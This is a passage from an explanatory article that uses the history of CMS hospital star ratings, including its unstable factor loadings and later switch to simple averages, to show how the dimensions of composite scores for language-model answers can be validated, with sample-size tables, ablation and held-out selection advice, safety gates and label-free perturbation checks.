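The model could also give a measure a negative loading, so a hospital that did better on the measure would get a slightly lower score. YNHHSC/CORE's 2017 document lists one to three negative loadings in the early releases, all close to zero. Some members of the expert panel advising on the method wanted to remove such measures because they might penalise good hospitals, while others thought the measures still carried information about quality.

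The measure of infections with the bacterium *C. difficile* shows the danger of removing measures too quickly. Its loading was −0.007 in July 2016, 0.001 in October and 0.03 in December, when it was significantly above zero. A rule that removed every measure with a negative loading would have dropped it in July and restored it in October. According to the document, removing one measure can also turn another's loading negative, because the model is refitted to the remaining measures.

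From February 2019, CMS removed only measures whose loadings were significantly below zero. In the unpublished ratings of July 2018, the rule would have affected one measure, infections after hysterectomy. YNHHSC/CORE's 2019 document gives that measure's loading as −0.01 in one place and −0.04 in another, and reports that negative loadings had little or no effect on the stars. CMS made the change mainly because hospitals found negative loadings hard to accept.

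Removing the measure may not have been the right repair. Fewer infections are better for patients regardless of the hospital's other scores. The negative loading therefore means that hospitals with good results on other safety measures do slightly worse on this one, not that the measure is scored in the wrong direction. Keeping it with a small positive weight would have preserved the information and rewarded hospitals for preventing infections.

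### Why CMS went back to simple averages

CMS first looked for ways to keep the model. One option split the safety group into surgical and medical measures, but PSI-90 still dominated the surgical half, with a loading of at least 0.90. A second option also replaced PSI-90 with its ten parts, but pressure ulcers then dominated the medical half. In the surgical half, the loading for complications of hip and knee replacement rose from 0.42 to 0.98 and fell back to 0.43 in successive releases. The expert panel generally opposed both options.

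Doctors had complained about the same instability. In The Hospitalist's *Continuing controversy*, Suparna Dutta of Rush University in Chicago said an analysis at Rush found that the weights of some measures changed with every release, so a single measure could have an outsized effect on a hospital's star rating.

CMS (2020) replaced the model with a simple average of the measures in each group. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC, 2021) says the change was made because the model was hard to understand and its loadings were unpredictable. Word & Brown's *CMS Outlines Long-Awaited Changes To Hospital Star Ratings* (2020) quotes CMS acknowledging that the model "may be challenging for stakeholders to understand and explain to others". A panel of the National Quality Forum (2020), which advises on health care measures, also supported the simple average.

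Equal weights suit hospital measures better than they suit most scores for language models. CMS had always excluded measures such as spending per patient, where it was unclear whether higher or lower was better. So it knew in advance the direction of every measure it used, which is the condition Dawes set for equal weights to work.

None of these reasons shows that the new ratings agree better with the true quality of hospitals. That is hard to check from CMS's records because the most obvious evidence of quality, such as deaths, infections and readmissions, is already part of the composite, which leaves little to serve as an independent reference signal. Prosa has the same problem. In the benchmark audits, an expert could at least check whether a particular question was faulty.

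Simple averages didn't remove all the instability either. According to slides from the Quality Reporting Center (2021), the measures in a group count equally, but their weights depend on how many of them a hospital reports. In a group of eight measures, each counts for an eighth of the group score if a hospital reports all eight, but a third if it reports only three. The same change in one measure moves the second hospital's group score nearly three times as far. The American Hospital Association's *Understanding CMS' Changes to Hospital Overall Star Ratings* (2022) reports that ratings remained volatile for hospitals with few measures, especially small and rural ones.

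## How to test whether a dimension earns its place

CMS couldn't easily check its new hospital ratings because the composite already contained the best evidence of quality. A developer can avoid this problem by setting aside some of that evidence before building the scorer.

### Fix the target and the reference signal

The first step is to write down the target, including whose judgement counts, and choose a reference signal that shares no inputs with any dimension. Shared inputs inflate the agreement between a dimension and the reference, as they did for semantic quality in the Proof of Quality study. The people who supply ratings shouldn't see the dimension scores, since that would inflate agreement too. It also helps to choose one measure of agreement at this stage, because choosing it later gives the developer another chance to pick a flattering result.

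Noise in people's ratings limits how strongly any score can correlate with them. If two people's ratings of the same answers correlate at 0.5, a perfect score would correlate at only about 0.71 with either person's ratings. Averaging the ratings of three such people raises that limit to 0.87.

### Measure each dimension on each task

The next step is to correlate each dimension with the reference signal separately for each task, and to calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval for each correlation. The usual method converts the correlation r to ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and converts both results back to correlations, where n is the number of labelled cases (answers with a reference score). With 385 cases and an observed correlation of 0.1, the interval runs from just above 0 to 0.2.

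With 385 cases, however, you would miss a true correlation of 0.1 about half the time, because the observed correlation would fall below 0.1 that often. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, you need about 780 cases.

| Correlation | Cases needed if this is the observed value | Cases needed for an 80% chance if this is the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,540 | 3,140 |
| 0.1 | 385 | 780 |
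| 0.2 | 97 | 194 |
| 0.3 | 44 | 85 |

These numbers apply to each task separately and assume that the cases are independent. In the study by Tian and colleagues, query-output alignment had a correlation of 0.102 with the reference signal on 1,000 summaries, but those summaries covered only 200 articles. Treating all 1,000 as independent gives an interval from −0.04 to 0.24 if only the articles are counted, compared with 0.04 to 0.16 if every summary is counted, so the dimension may have had no relation to summary quality. On questions, where the correlation was −0.571, even a sample size of 200 gives an interval from −0.66 to −0.47, so the correlation there is almost certainly negative.

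Testing many dimensions also produces false alarms. Six dimensions on two tasks give twelve intervals. If no dimension were related to the target, there would still be a 46 per cent chance that at least one of twelve independent intervals excluded zero. A surprising sign therefore needs confirmation on a second sample.

High agreement with human ratings doesn't rule out a damaging bias. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated a judge that rewarded length and used it to compare two versions of a feedback writer, one of which wrote more plainly and briefly. The judge agreed closely with human ratings (0.83 on a measure where 1 is perfect), but its scores showed no difference between the versions, even though the plainer one was 1.5 points better out of 25. Using 15 human ratings per version to estimate and subtract the judge's bias gave a difference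 of 1.43 points. Anyone using a composite to compare systems should check whether its errors differ between them, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 randomly chosen human labels per system.

### Criteria written for one prompt

A criterion written for a single prompt never has a sample this large in normal use. RRD's criterion about character evidence, for example, applies to one legal question, so its only cases are the answers to that question. Prosa had 16 answers per conversation, and with that many cases a correlation must reach about 0.50 before its confidence interval excludes zero. With eight cases, it must reach 0.70.

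A developer could generate 780 answers to one question and pay people to rate them, but those ratings wouldn't help with the criteria for the next question. Covering all 1,000 of Prosa's conversations would take 780,000 rated answers.

Validating the method that writes the criteria makes more sense. The developer runs it on several hundred prompts, each with a pair of answers that people have compared, and counts how often the resulting rubric picks the answer people preferred. About 194 pairs give an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a method that is right 60 per cent of the time from guessing. The developer can also pool criteria of the same kind, such as all prohibitions, and estimate their average edge across prompts. Neither test would catch a single bad criterion, so a person still has to read the criteria that matter most.

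### Compare the composite with its best part

Doing better than chance is too easy a test for a composite. The default Proof of Quality composite passed it easily but did much worse than semantic quality alone. A fair test compares the composite with its best single dimension on the same cases and reports an uncertainty interval for the difference. Detecting a small difference takes a very large sample. If two scores correlate at 0.95 with each other, it takes about 9,000 independent answers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap like 0.760 versus 0.754.

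The next step is to remove the dimensions one at a time and then in pairs. For a composite of six dimensions, that means 6 single removals and 15 pairs. Single removals can be misleading because a dimension's value depends on what else is in the composite (the ρ > rc rule). Suppose a developer adds both thoroughness and its exact opposite, brevity, to the composite in the earlier worked cases, each with a weight of 1. They cancel out, so agreement with the target stays at 0.75. Both look essential when removed singly, because agreement falls to 0.59 without brevity and to 0.50 without thoroughness, but removing both leaves it at 0.75.

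### Choose on one sample and report on another

Six dimensions can form 63 non-empty subsets, and the subset that does best on a sample will usually look better than it is. Suppose the six dimensions are unrelated to the target and to each other. The developer averages the dimensions in each subset and keeps the subset whose average correlates most highly with the target. Its true correlation is zero, but its observed correlation will average about 1.5 standard errors above zero. If the developer can also reverse the scoring of any dimension, there are 728 possible combinations, and the average rises to about 2.2 standard errors.

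| Labelled cases | Subset fixed in advance | Best of 63 subsets | Best of 728, with reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 385 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The best of the 63 subsets would have a 95 per cent interval entirely above zero about a quarter of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent of the time for a subset fixed in advance.

The remedy is to split the labelled cases at random, make every choice using one part, and score the final composite once on the other. All answers to the same prompt should go in the same part. Arawjo counts even informal adjustments as choices, such as editing a judge's instructions after reading through its disagreements with people.

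The same problem affects rankings of language models. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) ranked models on half the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks and rescored them on the other half. The top model's score was off by an average of 2.38 percentage points, which a statistical correction reduced to 0.73. The problem is worse with small samples. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied systems that repeatedly revise themselves and keep the best-scoring revisions. Their gains were overstated when measured on the same cases used to choose the revisions, by 10.8 points with the smallest samples and 1.8 with the largest.

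### A decision rule

| Decision | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Keep | Removing the dimension lowers agreement with the target |
| Down-weight | A smaller weight works better than both the current weight and zero |
| Gate | The dimension helps on some tasks or at some times, and a test can tell which in advance |
| Flip | The dimension is inverted on every task in two separate samples, and a known cause will keep it inverted |
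| Drop | None of the above |

Under this rule, the effect of removing a dimension takes priority over the sign of its correlation, so a useful suppressor such as brevity stays in. A suppressor needs retesting whenever the rest of the composite changes, because the bias it corrects may no longer be there.

With few labelled cases, a dimension may still be useful even if the interval includes zero. If its direction is beyond doubt, as with a count of factual errors, a modest positive weight is reasonable. Otherwise it seems safer to leave the dimension out until there are more labels.

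Fine-tuning the weights can wait until the bad dimensions have been removed. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and tried several ways of combining them, including RRD's whitened weights. None gave a consistent improvement.

Flipping has the strictest conditions because a correlation can stay negative for reasons that won't hold elsewhere. In the sky example, reversing the word counter puts the three answers in the right order, but it would also give a perfect score to an answer about football, which shares no words with the question. We can predict this failure because we know the negative correlation came from comparing answers that were all about the sky. Replacing the word counter would be a better repair.

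The customer-effort score, by contrast, is safe to reverse because its definition determines its direction. If nobody can explain why a dimension is inverted, dropping it usually loses little, as in the earlier worked example.

### When to keep a dimension that lowers the correlation

Correlation is a poor way to judge a dimension that detects rare but serious failures. Suppose one answer in 50 is unsafe, and readers often miss the danger, so they rate unsafe answers on average only half a standard deviation below the rest. Even a perfect safety check would correlate with their ratings at only 0.07, and you would need about 1,600 labelled cases for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that correlation. If the composite's agreement with the ratings is 0.75 and the check is uncorrelated with the composite, giving the check a weight above about 0.19 on the standardised scale reduces the agreement.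 The decision rule might well drop the check, which would be a mistake.

Such a dimension should stay outside the weighted sum. It can be reported separately if users want to trade it off for themselves, as with cost. A pass-or-fail condition is better if nothing else in the answer could make up for a failure.

*GAPS* (2025), a benchmark for medical answers, sets the whole score to zero if an answer contains one critical safety error. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets a training reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) uses a softer rule. If the safety score is at or below a threshold, it becomes the final score; otherwise, it is averaged with two other scores.

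These conditions need their own validation, because one mistake can reduce an otherwise good score to zero. Suppose a check catches 90 per cent of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones. Among 1,000 answers, 20 of them unsafe, it will flag 18 unsafe answers and 49 safe ones. Nearly three-quarters of the zeros would be wrong, so it may be better to have a person review flagged answers.

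The false-alarm and miss rates matter here, not the correlation. Measuring the miss rate requires deliberately collecting unsafe answers, since a random sample of 780 answers would contain only about 16 unsafe ones. Even if the check catches every one of 60 independent unsafe answers, its true miss rate could be as high as 5 per cent.

### What can be checked without labels

A developer without human ratings can test a dimension's direction by making an answer worse on purpose. Adding the question twice to the end of answer A in the sky example shouldn't raise the answer's relevance, but the word counter would give it a higher score. If a dimension's score were equally likely to rise or fall when an answer was damaged, it would fall in at least 15 of 20 pairs of original and damaged answers only 2 per cent of the time, so a small test can be informative.

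*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) creates altered answers with known expected scores and counts how often a judge gives those scores. *MAWILE* (2026) specifies how each kind of change should affect the verdict. Writing good tests for every scorer takes work, so *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) uses an AI agent to read a scorer's specification and devise suitable changes. These tests cover only the faults that a person or agent thought to introduce.

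*Align Before You Combine* (2026) uses invented cases to put scores on a common scale. The method takes several features with a known direction, such as a house's size and age, and sets each to five levels from low to high. With four groups of features, this gives 5⁴ = 625 invented cases. The method uses each scorer's mean and standard deviation on these cases to standardise its scores on real ones, then takes the plain average of the standardised scores as the composite.

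The researchers tested this on three datasets, using labels only to check the results. The breast cancer figures are the probability that a randomly chosen malignant case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, and those for the other datasets are Spearman correlations.

| Dataset | Best single scorer | Average of raw scores | Standardised on the real data | Standardised on artificial cases |
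|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.815 | 0.859 | 0.908 | 0.890 |
| Breast cancer | 0.971 | 0.957 | 0.983 | 0.984 |
| Wine quality | 0.476 | 0.192 | 0.546 | 0.556 |

The composite did better than the best single scorer on all three datasets, even though finding the best scorer requires labels. But ordinary standardising did better on house prices and about as well on the other two. Most of the gain on wine came from fixing the scale. The sulphur dioxide scorer produced much larger numbers than the others, so the raw average was barely better than that scorer alone (0.172). The main advantage of artificial cases is that the scale stays the same when the real sample changes.

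The method can't repair an inverted dimension, because it assumes that all the scorers already point the same way. The researchers set those directions by hand, for example by subtracting volatile acidity from the wine score. But testing cases whose correct order is known can reveal an inversion. In a separate test on home energy efficiency, a language model used inspection notes describing progressively better heating systems to score how much each system needed upgrading. The researchers averaged the standardised score with the score from a fixed formula, whose inputs they held at a middle level. The average fell from 1.10 to −0.57, as it should, with a tie between the two best levels. Because only the notes changed, a rise would have revealed a fault in the language model's scores.

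Agreement between evaluators gives weaker evidence. Ahn estimates each judge's reliability separately for each dimension, because a judge that is good at rating coherence may be poor at rating relevance. Doing so raised correlations with human ratings by 0.004 to 0.015, but the method can't detect a bias that all the judges share.

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, combine several such checks to narrow the field before experts spend time on it. Their procedure has six stages:

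1. Define what to measure.
2. Look for missing, invalid or constant scores.
3. Compare cheap local judges with two large commercial ones.
4. Test whether judges favour models from their own family.
5. See whether the final choice depends on the judge.
6. Compare the judges with experts.

The team tried the first five stages on an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Five judges scored 1,200 answers on seven dimensions. In the second stage, the team found that in four of six test conditions, one commercial judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, had given every answer full marks for following instructions. They eliminated one of the three local judges in the third stage and found no clear favouritism in the fourth. In the fifth, no dimension separated the two best versions of the coach under the team's rule, so the team preferred one only tentatively.

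The team also compared 35 answers that ran on to the length limit with 365 normal ones. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the faulty answers slightly higher completeness scores, 0.807 against 0.781, which DeShong and colleagues call the wrong direction. That may be too harsh, because most of the faulty answers had finished their feedback before drifting into repetition or invention, so they could have been complete. The difference is also small, and the team gives no interval. I would treat it as a reason to read those 35 answers, not to reverse or drop the dimension.

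No expert has graded any of the coach's answers, and the training data and model answers were machine-written. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that judges can agree and still be wrong. Their procedure can rule out some bad judges, but only the sixth stage could show that a remaining judge is good.

### Recheck after a change

A dimension that passes these tests can fail later. In the Proof of Quality experiments, two evaluators changed from harmless to inverted, or the reverse, within a month. A new task, answering model, evaluator or set of instructions is a reason to test again. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) recommends looking beyond accuracy, and measures a judge's biases and how much its errors overlap with other judges' errors.

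The damaged-answer tests take little enough effort to rerun after every change. A fixed set of labelled answers can show whether a new evaluator scores them differently, but a new task or answering model requires new labels. Detecting a serious reversal takes fewer new labels than the first validation needed, because 85 cases give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of −0.3.

Choosing carefully which answers people rate can further reduce the number of ratings needed. *Metric Match* (2026) uses machine-made labels to choose a representative set of answers, which cut the human ratings needed for a given accuracy by 32.5 per cent on average. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends collecting more human ratings where a language model's ratings predict them poorly. The analysis then has to allow for the uneven sampling.

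Tian and colleagues also advise watching for drift in the scores, such as a change in typical answer length, and keeping a strong single evaluator as a fallback. If a recheck fails, the developer can switch to that evaluator while finding out which dimension has changed.
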